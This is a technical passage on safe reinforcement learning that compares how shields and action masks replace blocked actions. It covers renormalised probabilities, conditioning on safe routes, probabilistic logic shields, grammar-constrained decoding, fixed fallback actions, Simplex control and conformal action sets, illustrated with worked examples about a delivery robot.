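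### What the formula assumes about ratios

Renormalising keeps the ratio between any two allowed actions the same:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ok}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ok}}(b \mid s)} = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)}$$

Researchers who study human decisions call this assumption Luce's choice axiom, after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. Under this axiom, if the robot was 2.4 times as likely to wait as to take the detour when it could cross, it should still be 2.4 times as likely to wait when it can't.

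Under a plain entropy bonus, the ideal policy is a softmax of $Q/\tau$, which satisfies the axiom exactly. If the shield blocks one action once, the ideal policy over the remaining actions is the same softmax without the blocked action's term, which is what renormalising produces.

The axiom fails when some actions are near-duplicates. Suppose a different robot can cross on the left side of the road, cross on the right side, or wait, with probabilities of 40%, 25% and 35%. A parked van obstructs the left side, so the shield blocks that action. If the two ways of crossing are practically the same, the robot should now cross on the right 65% of the time, because it originally crossed 65% of the time. Renormalising instead gives crossing on the right 42% and waiting 58%, so the robot is now more likely to wait than to cross.

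The designer could fix this by grouping the two ways of crossing, first choosing between crossing and waiting, and then renormalising within the group. But whether to group them depends on why the shield intervened. If it blocked the left side because of flooding, the right side may be flooded too, and moving the left side's probability there would be a mistake.

The imitation-trained driving policy at the junction breaks the axiom for another reason. If the left turn were closed, the drivers who know the area would take the slow route, which would reverse the ratio between the other two actions.

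### Staying within the rules from start to finish

Renormalising adjusts each decision separately, so it doesn't account for whether an allowed action leads to a state where the policy puts most of its probability on forbidden actions.

Suppose the robot's policy is to take the main road 70% of the time and a side street 30% of the time. At the end of the main road, it turns left 90% of the time and right 10%. At the end of the side street, it turns left 20% of the time and right 80%. The shield forbids only left turns.

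At the first junction, the shield allows both roads, so the probabilities stay at 70% and 30%. At the second, renormalising makes the robot turn right every time. But the original policy produced the permitted routes in very different proportions:

| Route | Original policy | Renormalising at each step | Conditioning on the whole route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road, then right | 7% | 70% | 23% |
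| Side street, then right | 24% | 30% | 77% |
| Either road, then left | 69% | 0% | 0% |

The last column answers a different question: among the complete routes that obey the rules, how often would the original policy have taken each one? We could find out by simulating the original policy many times and discarding every run with a left turn. Bayes' rule gives the same answer directly:

$$\pi(a \mid s, \text{safe}) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\,P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)}{P(\text{safe} \mid s)}$$

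Here $P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the agent breaks no rule from then on if it takes action $a$ and then follows its original policy. For the main road, the result is $0.7 \times 0.1 / 0.31 \approx 0.23$. *AdapTrack* (2025), a paper on generating text under constraints, aims to preserve the ratio between the probabilities of any two complete valid sequences. Renormalising at each step preserves only the ratios between the probabilities of the options allowed at that step.

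This weighting can prevent the robot from waiting forever at the closed crossing. If the robot waits there, it has a 98% chance of trying to cross at the next step under its original policy. Its chance of eventually leaving without trying to cross is only about 0.8%, so waiting gets a weight of 0.008, while the detour and parking get weights of 1. The new probabilities are 1.2% for waiting, 62% for the detour and 37% for parking, so the best action, the detour, is now the most likely. If crossing is blocked for only one step, every weight is 1 and the formula gives the same result as ordinary renormalising.

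However, conditioning on the whole route requires knowing or estimating where the shield will intervene later, and the weights still don't measure how good each action is. Suppose the route along the main road is worth 10 and the one along the side street is worth 5. Renormalising at each step would earn 8.5 on average, while conditioning on the whole route would earn only 6.1. The conditioned policy usually avoids the main road because the original policy usually turned left there, even though turning right would have earned more.

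### Probabilistic logic shields

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, use the same weighting when it is uncertain whether an action is safe. Their shield uses noisy sensor readings and a set of logical rules to calculate the probability that each action is safe, then multiplies the policy's probability of taking that action by the result, so it doesn't have to classify actions as safe or unsafe. If every safety probability is 0 or 1, this is ordinary renormalising.

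They prove that the shielded policy is always at least as safe as the original under the shield's own safety model. If $X$ is the safety probability of an action drawn from the original policy, the original policy's safety is $\mathbb{E}[X]$ and the shielded policy's is $\mathbb{E}[X^2]/\mathbb{E}[X]$. The second is at least as large as the first because the mean of a square is at least the square of the mean.

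A shielded policy that is "at least as safe" as the original may still be far from safe. In their example, a car's policy accelerates 50% of the time. There is an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead, and accelerating into an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time, so accelerating has only a 28% chance of being safe. Even if all the other actions were perfectly safe, the shielded car would still accelerate 22% of the time ($0.14/0.64$). A shield that blocked any action with a safety probability below 50% would never let it accelerate.

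By default, the shield considers only whether the next step is safe. Yang and colleagues tested longer horizons in a version of Pacman in which the agent collects stars and avoids moving fires:

| Steps ahead | Normalised return | Normalised violations | Evaluation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.01 s |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.08 s |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.66 s |
| 4 | – | – | 27.39 s |

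Looking further ahead improved both safety and reward, but the computation required grew so quickly that the paper does not report return or violations for four steps. A follow-up, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), says that writing exact rules for several steps may be cumbersome.

In three simple games with noisy sensors, agents trained with this shield committed 51% fewer violations than agents without a shield and 25% fewer than agents with a yes-or-no shield, and they earned slightly more reward. But the shield was active throughout training, and training also penalised unsafe behaviour directly. The network could therefore learn probabilities that worked well after the shield reweighted them. Yang and colleagues note that the policy underneath the shield will probably differ from one learned without a shield. The results therefore don't show how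 well the formula would work if it were applied only after training.

### Masking the output of a language model

Many masks for language models are added after training. For example, a program that needs output in a strict format, such as a database query, can block every token that would make a valid result impossible and renormalise the rest. This is called grammar-constrained decoding, because the rules that define which strings are valid are called a grammar.

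In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) show how much renormalising can distort the output. Their grammar accepts 00000 and every five-digit binary string that starts with 1, which makes 17 valid strings. If the model assigns equal probability to all five-digit binary strings, each valid string should have a probability of 1/17. But both 0 and 1 are allowed as the first digit, so the model starts with 0 half the time. Every later digit must then be 0, which gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

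The example comes from *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which tested this grammar on Mixtral-8x7B. When asked for a binary string ending in 1, the model succeeded about 90% of the time without a mask, but only 30% of the time with one. Whenever the model started with 0, the mask forced it to write 00000, a string that the grammar allows but that doesn't end in 1.

Park and colleagues call the missing weight "expected future grammaticality", the probability that the model would produce a valid string if it continued without constraints from that point. Calculating this exactly would require covering every possible continuation, so they estimate it with an algorithm called ASAp.

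ASAp starts with ordinary masking, giving every allowed token a weight of 1. After generating 00000, it calculates that the model's continuations after the first 0 would almost always have been invalid, so it sharply lowers the weight of starting with 0. The estimated weights are never too low, and with enough samples the output distribution converges to the correct one. In tests on writing programs and parsing sentences, ASAp often produced outputs with higher probability under the model than those from ordinary masking.

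*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it begins to converge. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model once for each grammar, using 1,000 unconstrained outputs labelled as valid or invalid. The model predicts each token's weight from information that the masking program already tracks. They measured how far the results were from the correct distribution using KL divergence, which is larger the more two distributions differ. On average, the best versions reduced it to between a fifth and a quarter of its value under ordinary masking. These versions took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long.

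A robot can't use ASAp directly, because ASAp relies on discarding bad strings and starting again, and a robot can't undo a turn into the wrong street. It would have to estimate the weights in a simulator or from logs. These methods are also designed only to reproduce the model's relative probabilities for valid outputs, which helps only if better outputs have higher probabilities.

Masks can also affect accuracy. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that accuracy can fall significantly when the units of a grammar don't line up with the model's tokens. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), masks that matched the code the model was supposed to write helped a 2-billion-parameter model more than a 32-billion-parameter one. *GrammarRL* (2026) applies the mask during reinforcement learning instead of adding it afterwards, so that training rewards the outputs the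 masked model produces.

### Training with a mask and then removing it

Huang and Ontañón ran an experiment on masks in reinforcement learning that tests the reverse of adding a shield to a finished policy. They trained agents to gather resources in μRTS, a simple strategy game, on maps of four sizes. At each step, the agent has to select a unit on the map and give it an order. Usually only two units are selectable, so a random selection is valid 12.5% of the time on the smallest map but only about 0.3% on the largest.

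Some agents had a mask that blocked invalid selections. Others could make any selection, with penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action. The researchers also took the agents trained with a mask and tested them without it. These are the average returns over four training runs:

| Map size | Mask in training and testing | Best result with a penalty | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
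| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

The masked agents solved the task on every map. On the three larger maps, the agents trained with penalties hardly learned anything. Removing the mask reduced the return by more than half on the two largest maps, where at least 150 of the agents' 200 or fewer actions were invalid. Huang and Ontañón conclude that the agents with the mask removed still did much better than the ones trained with penalties, but that isn't true on the smallest map.

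The mask also affects what the agent learns. Suppose four actions have equal logits, the mask blocks the third, and the agent takes the first and gets a return of 1. The update changes the logits in proportion to +0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. The blocked action's logit gets no update from that state, which is how the masked Craftax agents came to give high probabilities to an impossible action.

A shield added to a finished policy instead forces the agent to choose among actions it could have tried but usually didn't. The drop from 40 to 17 therefore doesn't measure how much an agent would lose when a new shield blocks its first choice.

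In *Gym-μRTS*, Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) later trained agents on the full game. Masking all invalid actions improved performance considerably, while masking only some of them had little effect. This is further evidence for masking during training, but it doesn't test a mask added after training either.

### Adding a mask to a finished policy

In the master's thesis *Dynamic interval restrictions on action spaces in deep reinforcement learning*, Grams (2023) tested agents under restrictions that were new to them. The agents learned to cross an empty square map by choosing a direction at each step. Grams then added obstacles and restricted the agents to directions that wouldn't cause a collision. The restrictions were the agents' only information about the obstacles.

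In the thesis, Grams compared several ways of handling the restrictions, including replacing forbidden actions with random allowed ones and moving in the nearest allowed direction. Grams concludes that masking the values of discrete actions was the only effective method for agents trained without restrictions. This supports choosing the action with the next-highest Q-value, at least in a simple navigation task where many directions lead towards the goal.

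Grams's experiment doesn't show that Q-values are better than renormalised probabilities. Before any obstacles were added, the agent with masked Q-values reached the goal in all six test runs, while a policy-gradient agent with discrete masking reached it in four. Grams had mistakenly trained the policy-gradient agent with settings chosen for a different method and had no time to repeat the work. Those settings could account for any difference between the two agents after the obstacles appeared.

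Gumaan's ban on repeating a failed tool call also masked an action of an already trained policy. However, the failed call stayed in the conversation and changed the model's probabilities, so the experiment didn't test renormalising the original probabilities.

An engineer who has already measured the regret of every allowed action in the states where the shield intervenes could properly test a renormalised draw with little extra work. If the same rule handles later blocks, the draw's expected regret is the average of those regrets, weighted by the renormalised probabilities. Comparing it with the expected regret of a uniform draw would show whether the policy's probabilities for the allowed actions contain useful information. For the robot's one-step block, the expected regret is 1.8 for the renormalised draw and 3.3 for the uniform draw.

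## Substituting a fixed safe action, and when to prefer it

Running a fixed safe action does not depend on the policy's outputs, unlike taking the runner-up or sampling from the renormalised probabilities. A designer can use the fixed action whenever an action is blocked, or only when the shield rejects everything the policy suggests.

The post-shield that Alshiekh and colleagues proposed keeps it in reserve. At each step, the agent submits a list of actions in order of preference, and the shield runs the first safe one. If no action on the list is safe, the shield runs a safe action that isn't on it. This fallback is "arbitrary but fixed". It can be any safe action, but the shield has to run the same one whenever the same situation occurs. (A random fallback also works if its probabilities never change. The agent and the shield then still form an ordinary MDP, and learning algorithms that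 converge in an MDP converge here too.)

The experiment tested lists of one and three actions in a 15 by 9 grid. A robot had to visit two coloured regions in order without hitting a wall or another robot that circled the centre. It learned a table of Q-values as it went. The robot found the best path only when it had a three-action list and no penalty for unsafe suggestions. With a one-action list or a penalty, it settled on a worse path.

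The robot could move in only four directions, so a three-action list determined every substitute. If the shield rejected all three, only the fourth was left. With a one-action list, the shield chose the substitute arbitrarily. The agent's ranking therefore seems to have been worth using, at least without penalties.

But this robot was still learning, and a longer list also gave it more to learn from. When the shield rejected a suggestion, the robot updated the values of both the rejected action and the action that ran. A three-action list allowed up to four updates in one step. The better path may have come from the extra updates, the better substitutes or both, so we can't tell from this result which substitute suits a fixed policy.

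### What a fixed action buys

Engineers can verify a fixed action before the system runs. At the delivery robot's crossing, the runner-up could be to wait, take the detour or park, depending on what else the shield blocks. To know in advance what the robot will do, engineers have to examine all three actions in every state where a block might happen. With a fixed action, they only have to examine one in each state.

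The value of a fixed safe action also takes fewer simulated runs to estimate. If single returns have a standard deviation of 10, 400 runs of parking give a standard error of 0.5. Dividing those runs evenly among three actions gives about 0.87 for each.

A fixed action also saves time during operation. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues explain in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that checking every discrete action takes time proportional to the number of actions, whereas a fallback controller can supply one safe action in constant time. They consider such a controller the only feasible replacement in complex situations that need a fast response.

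Sometimes the allowed actions haven't been determined when the agent has to act. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022), the shield calculates which actions will be safe at the next decision point while the agent is still travelling there. If the agent arrives before the calculation finishes, the shield hasn't yet approved any actions, and there is no approved second choice to use. The method is therefore suitable only where the agent can do something else in the meantime, such as wait.

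The safe action doesn't have to be one that the policy can choose. The designers could give the delivery robot an emergency brake that it never used in training.

### What it costs

The most obvious drawback of a fixed safe action is lost reward. The robot loses 7 if it parks when the block lasts only one step. The agent can also stall, because a fixed action that leaves it in the same state can repeat forever, as waiting does at a permanently closed crossing. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overly cautious safety check could leave a car standing at the side of the road forever.

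An agent in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) had to cross a grid while avoiding patrolling robots. It learned to stay in a corner that they couldn't reach, and its average reward was −100, compared with 991 for the best policy. A fixed action of staying put in that corner would have had the same effect.

Carr and colleagues prove that an agent eventually reaches its goal under two conditions. The shield must keep it out of dead ends, and the agent must keep trying every allowed action in any state it keeps returning to. A random draw that gives every allowed action some probability meets the second condition, but a fixed action may not. Even with random draws, reaching the goal can take a long time. In one of their test environments, an agent that chose randomly among the allowed actions reached the goal in only 8%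 of episodes. A designer could let the system repeat the fixed action a few times before it draws at random or calls an operator.

In some states, stopping is dangerous. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Water can flow in at up to 2 litres per second, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch. Opening the valve could add 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield blocks opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. When the level is too low, the shield forces the valve open. Neither "open" nor "closed" is safe in every state, so the designer needs a rule that gives a safe action for each state.

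### Handing control to a safe controller

A shield that only rules out bad states can eventually block every action, as Carr and colleagues point out. The designer therefore has to make sure the safe action will still be available when the system needs it.

In the Simplex architecture, a design from control engineering, a learned controller normally runs the system. Engineers also provide a simpler base controller that they have proved safe within some region of states. According to Könighofer and colleagues, a switch gives control to the base controller when the next step would otherwise take the system out of that region.

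Suppose the robot drives at 2 metres per second and can slow down by 1 metre per second every second, so it needs 2 metres to stop. It makes one decision per second, and an obstacle is 5 metres ahead. If it drives on for another second, it will still have 3 metres, which is enough to stop, so the switch does nothing. At 3 metres, driving on for another second would leave only 1 metre, which is too little, so the base controller brakes immediately and the robot stops 1 metre from the obstacle.

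A related method, model predictive shielding, predicts the state each action would lead to and checks whether the safe controller could get from there to a permanently safe state within a set number of steps. If it couldn't, the system runs the safe controller instead.

Könighofer and colleagues argue that a shield interferes less than these designs because it leaves the agent free to choose any safe action. If the robot could also swerve around an obstacle 1 metre away, a shield that accounted for swerving would let it drive on when the obstacle was 3 metres away, but a Simplex switch whose base controller can only brake would not.

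A Simplex design can also use the runner-up. If the first choice fails the test, the system tests the runner-up the same way and gives control to the base controller only if the runner-up fails too. If the runner-up passes, the robot can try it for one step and still stop safely afterwards, provided the engineers' model of the dangers is correct.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues compared three ways of enforcing safety:

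- *Masking* lets the agent choose only from the safe actions.
- *Replacement* substitutes a safe action for an unsafe one, either at random or using a fallback controller.
- *Projection* runs the safe action closest to the agent's choice. This needs a measure of distance, which may not exist for discrete actions such as waiting and parking.

The experiments used five algorithms to train agents on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and steadying a drone, and repeated each training run ten times. All three methods prevented safety violations. On the drone task, replacement earned the highest reward on average over the five algorithms.

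These drone results are for agents trained with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, using discrete actions and no penalty for unsafe suggestions. Each row covers 30 test episodes, and a reward closer to zero is better.

| Method | Average reward | Standard deviation | Steps altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | −0.13 | 0.16 | 2% |
| Masking | −0.25 | 0.14 | – |
| Fallback controller | −0.34 | 0.13 | 41% |
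| Projection | −0.34 | 0.14 | 46% |

The table's better result for random safe actions is only weak evidence for preferring them to a fixed one, because each agent was tested with the method it trained with. The agent with random replacement had learned to suggest safe actions so reliably that only 2% of its steps were substitutes, so its reward mainly reflects its own first choices. Penalising unsafe suggestions during training reduced the fallback controller's share of steps from 41% to 1%, and the average reward rose to −0.19.

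The DQN results need the same caution. A masked DQN takes the allowed action with the highest Q-value, which is the runner-up when only the first choice is blocked. It averaged −0.15, while every version with replacement averaged between −0.05 and −0.07. But masking also changed what the network learned, so this gap doesn't show that a finished network's runner-up is worse than a random action.

Krasowski and colleagues say it is still unclear how much the choice of replacement matters, especially in complex tasks. They also cite a study of energy systems by Ceusters and colleagues in which a fallback controller outperformed random replacement, the reverse of the order in the table. Neither study shows which substitute is best for a policy trained without a shield.

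### Hazards that two actions share

Actions that do almost the same thing tend to earn almost the same reward, so the second-ranked action often resembles the blocked one. It may also pose the danger that led to the block, and the shield may have no rule against it.

Suppose the robot's second choice is to cross the road 20 metres further along. The shield has a sensor at the marked crossing that detects ice and roadworks, but no information about the road further along. Roadworks affect only the marked crossing, whereas ice covers the whole road. The robot's state doesn't include information about ice or roadworks.

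| Condition | Share of all days | Share of days with a block | Value of crossing further along |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0% | 9 |
| Roadworks | 5% | 50% | 9 |
| Ice | 5% | 50% | −50 |

Crossing further along is worth about 6 averaged over all days, and the robot may have learned that value correctly. But on days when the shield blocks the marked crossing, crossing further along is worth −20.5. Parking is worth 2, so it is the better substitute unless ice causes fewer than about 12% of the blocks.

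The block is evidence of ice, but the robot's Q-value doesn't reflect that evidence. More training on ordinary days wouldn't help, because the average over all days is already correct. The designer would have to measure the action's value on days when the shield intervenes, or add the reason for the block to the robot's state.

The training reward in this example included the harm from ice, but an agent that trains behind a shield may never experience the harm. Könighofer and colleagues explain that the agent can then mistake an unsafe action for a safe alternative, because it has never received a penalty for that action. They trained deep Q-learning agents to play a two-player version of Snake. In most experiments, the final policies from shielded training behaved less safely than those from unshielded training, even when the shielded agents received penalties for blocked actions.

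Projection replaces the blocked action with the most similar safe one, and Krasowski and colleagues found two problems with this. The closest safe action is often on the boundary of the safe set, where a small numerical error can make it unsafe. It also tends to leave fewer safe actions at the next step. They cite Fisac and colleagues, who argue that the action that takes the system furthest from danger performs better in uncertain real-world conditions. Parking has a similar advantage at the crossing because it keeps the robot off the road, whatever the reason for the block.

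### Comparing the runner-up with the safe action

If the shield's rules cover the relevant dangers, the remaining question is which substitute is worth more. A cautious system can decide this separately for each state. It takes the runner-up $a_2$ only if a lower bound on its value is above the value of the safe action:

$$\hat Q(s,a_2) - b - 1.645 \times \text{SE} \;>\; Q(s,a_{\text{safe}})$$

Here $\hat Q$ is the estimated value, $b$ is a correction for overestimation bias, and SE is the standard error. If the errors are normally distributed, subtracting 1.645 standard errors gives a one-sided 95% lower bound, which exceeds the true value 5% of the time.

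Suppose the shield blocks both crossing and waiting, so the detour is the runner-up. Its estimated value is 6, with a bias correction of 1 and a standard error of 3. The lower bound is $6 - 1 - 1.645 \times 3 \approx 0.1$, which is below parking's value of 2, so the robot parks.

The designers then simulate the detour 100 times from this state. The average return is 5, with a standard error of 1 if single returns have a standard deviation of 10. The average needs no bias correction, because the designers didn't use these simulations to select the action. The bound is now about 3.4, so the robot takes the detour. About 30 simulations with the same average would have been enough, because the detour passes once its standard error is below 1.8.

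A system that only wanted the highest expected value would have taken the detour immediately, since the corrected estimate of 5 is above 2. This table shows how often each rule would choose the detour, depending on its true value:

| True value of the detour | Expected-value rule, SE 3 | Cautious rule, SE 3 | Expected-value rule, SE 1 | Cautious rule, SE 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 0.4% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
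| 2 (same as parking) | 50% | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 84% | 26% | 99.9% | 91% |

With a standard error of 3, the cautious rule usually rejects a detour worth 3 more than parking. When every runner-up is worth either −1 or 5, the cautious rule would do better on average only if at least 79% were worth −1.

In return, if the runner-up in a state is no better than the safe action, the system has at most a 5% chance of adopting the runner-up. This limit matters because a fixed policy would repeat the mistake every time its first choice is blocked in that state. The margin also gives some protection against errors that the standard error doesn't include, such as a danger missing from the reward.

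The right amount of caution depends on how much harm a bad substitute could do. With a standard error of 3, the detour passes if the designer subtracts less than one standard error, which corresponds to a confidence bound of about 84%. A margin that small could be reasonable if the worst outcome is a late parcel, but not if it is a collision.

The designer also needs a stricter threshold if the system tests several alternatives and takes any that passes. If three actions are no better than parking and are tested independently, at least one could pass 14% of the time. Subtracting 2.13 standard errors instead of 1.645 lowers this to about 5%.

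### Where the bound comes from

The designer has to make sure that the estimate describes the right quantity before calculating its standard error. The stored Q-value of 9 for waiting doesn't apply at a permanently closed crossing, however many samples support it.

The designer can correct this by recalculating the values with the shield included. Alshiekh and colleagues model this as the original MDP with the unsafe actions removed and the shield's memory added to the state. For a DQN, Krasowski and colleagues take the maximum in the learning target over only the actions allowed in the next state. This assumes that the agent takes the best allowed action at every later step. A fixed policy that parks at every later block may collect less reward, so the designer should use the value of what the system will actually do there. In a small problem with known probabilities, the designer can calculate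 these values exactly and needs no standard error. In other cases, the designer can estimate the error in several ways.

*Visit counts* are the simplest way to judge how reliable an action's estimated value is. If single returns have a standard deviation of 10, the average of 11 samples of the detour has a standard error of about 3, and the average of 100 samples has a standard error of 1. This calculation suits averages of observed returns better than a network's Q-values, which also depend on training in other states.

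An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained separately on the same problem. If five networks value the detour at 9, 9, 6, 3 and 3, their average is 6 and their standard deviation is 3. If their errors were independent, the standard error of the average would be $3/\sqrt{5}$, or about 1.3. Networks that learn from the same data may share errors, so it is safer to use 3. Even 3 is too small if all five networks are wrong in the same direction.

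*Simulated runs* with the shield on include the effect of later blocks, but their standard error doesn't account for differences between the simulator and the real world. If the simulator might overrate the detour by 2, the bound of 3.4 falls to 1.4 and the robot should park. Some simulations could run between decisions, when Könighofer and colleagues check which actions are safe, if the simulator is fast enough to estimate those actions' values in that time.

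### Sets of good actions

Some policies output a set of allowed actions for each situation instead of one action or a full ranking. Carr and colleagues call these permissive policies, and they define a shield as a permissive policy whose actions all keep the agent safe.

A set can also be based on value. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (Si and Wei, 2026) defines a target set of every action whose optimal Q-value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the robot's set at the crossing contains crossing and waiting. If the shield blocks crossing once, waiting is still in the set and lowers the return by only 1.

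The small loss applies to a single decision. An agent that gives up $\varepsilon$ at every step can lose up to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in total. For the robot this is 10, the entire value of crossing, which it loses if it waits forever. To limit the total loss to 1, the designer would need $\varepsilon = 0.1$, which would remove waiting from the set.

Si and Wei designed their method for recommender systems, which have to narrow a large catalogue down to a short list. A network gives each item a score, with lower scores being better, and the system keeps every item whose score is at or below a threshold $\tau$. The system then adjusts the threshold using its recent errors, an approach that comes from conformal inference:

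$$\tau_{t+1} = \tau_t + \eta(e_t - \alpha)$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the set missed every good item and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a miss raises the threshold by 0.095 and a success lowers it by 0.005. These changes balance at one miss for every 19 successes, a miss rate of 5%. Si and Wei prove that the observed miss rate approaches the target if the scores stay bounded, even while the network and the policy keep changing.

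The guarantee covers the average over a whole run, not each state, which limits its use for a system behind a shield. If the shield intervenes in 2% of decisions, the set could miss every good action in all of those states and still meet a 5% target. The set also counts as a success if it contains just one good action, which might be the one the shield has just blocked. The designer would therefore have to remove blocked actions first and track the miss rate separately for states where the shield intervenes. Finally, the system doesn't know the optimal values, so it counts misses against an observable substitute for the target set. The guarantee applies to value only if that substitute is accurate.

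A policy can choose badly even from a set that always contains the best action. Si and Wei show this with a single state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0. A set containing both actions always includes the best one, but a policy that always takes the other gets no reward.

They therefore divide the loss in each state into two parts. For a set $D(s)$ and a policy that takes action $a$ from it,

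$$\underbrace{V^*(s) - \max_{b \in D(s)} Q^*(s,b)}_{\text{filtering loss}} \;+\; \underbrace{\max_{b \in D(s)} Q^*(s,b) - Q^*(s,a)}_{\text{selection loss}}$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the value of the best action when nothing is blocked. The discounted sum of these losses over all the states the agent visits equals the total value lost. If the shield blocks crossing for one step and the robot parks, the filtering loss is 1 and the selection loss is 7. The selection loss here is the same as the runner-up regret.

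The two can differ when blocks last longer, because both parts of the formula use values that assume no later blocking. At a permanently closed crossing, each step of waiting has a filtering loss of 1 and no selection loss, so a system that minimised selection loss would wait forever, and its losses would add up to 10 over time. The detour has a filtering loss of 1 and a selection loss of 3, but these occur only once, for a total of 4.

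In tests on two recommendation datasets, at least one version of the method recommended the most varied items in each of 19 configurations, while users' session lengths remained competitive. That is useful for a recommender, but variety doesn't show whether the method finds good substitutes for a blocked action.

If no item passes the threshold, Si and Wei's system keeps the one with the best score. This makes sense for films, where a poor recommendation does little harm. A robot behind a shield could instead run its fixed safe action when no allowed action scores well enough to pass.
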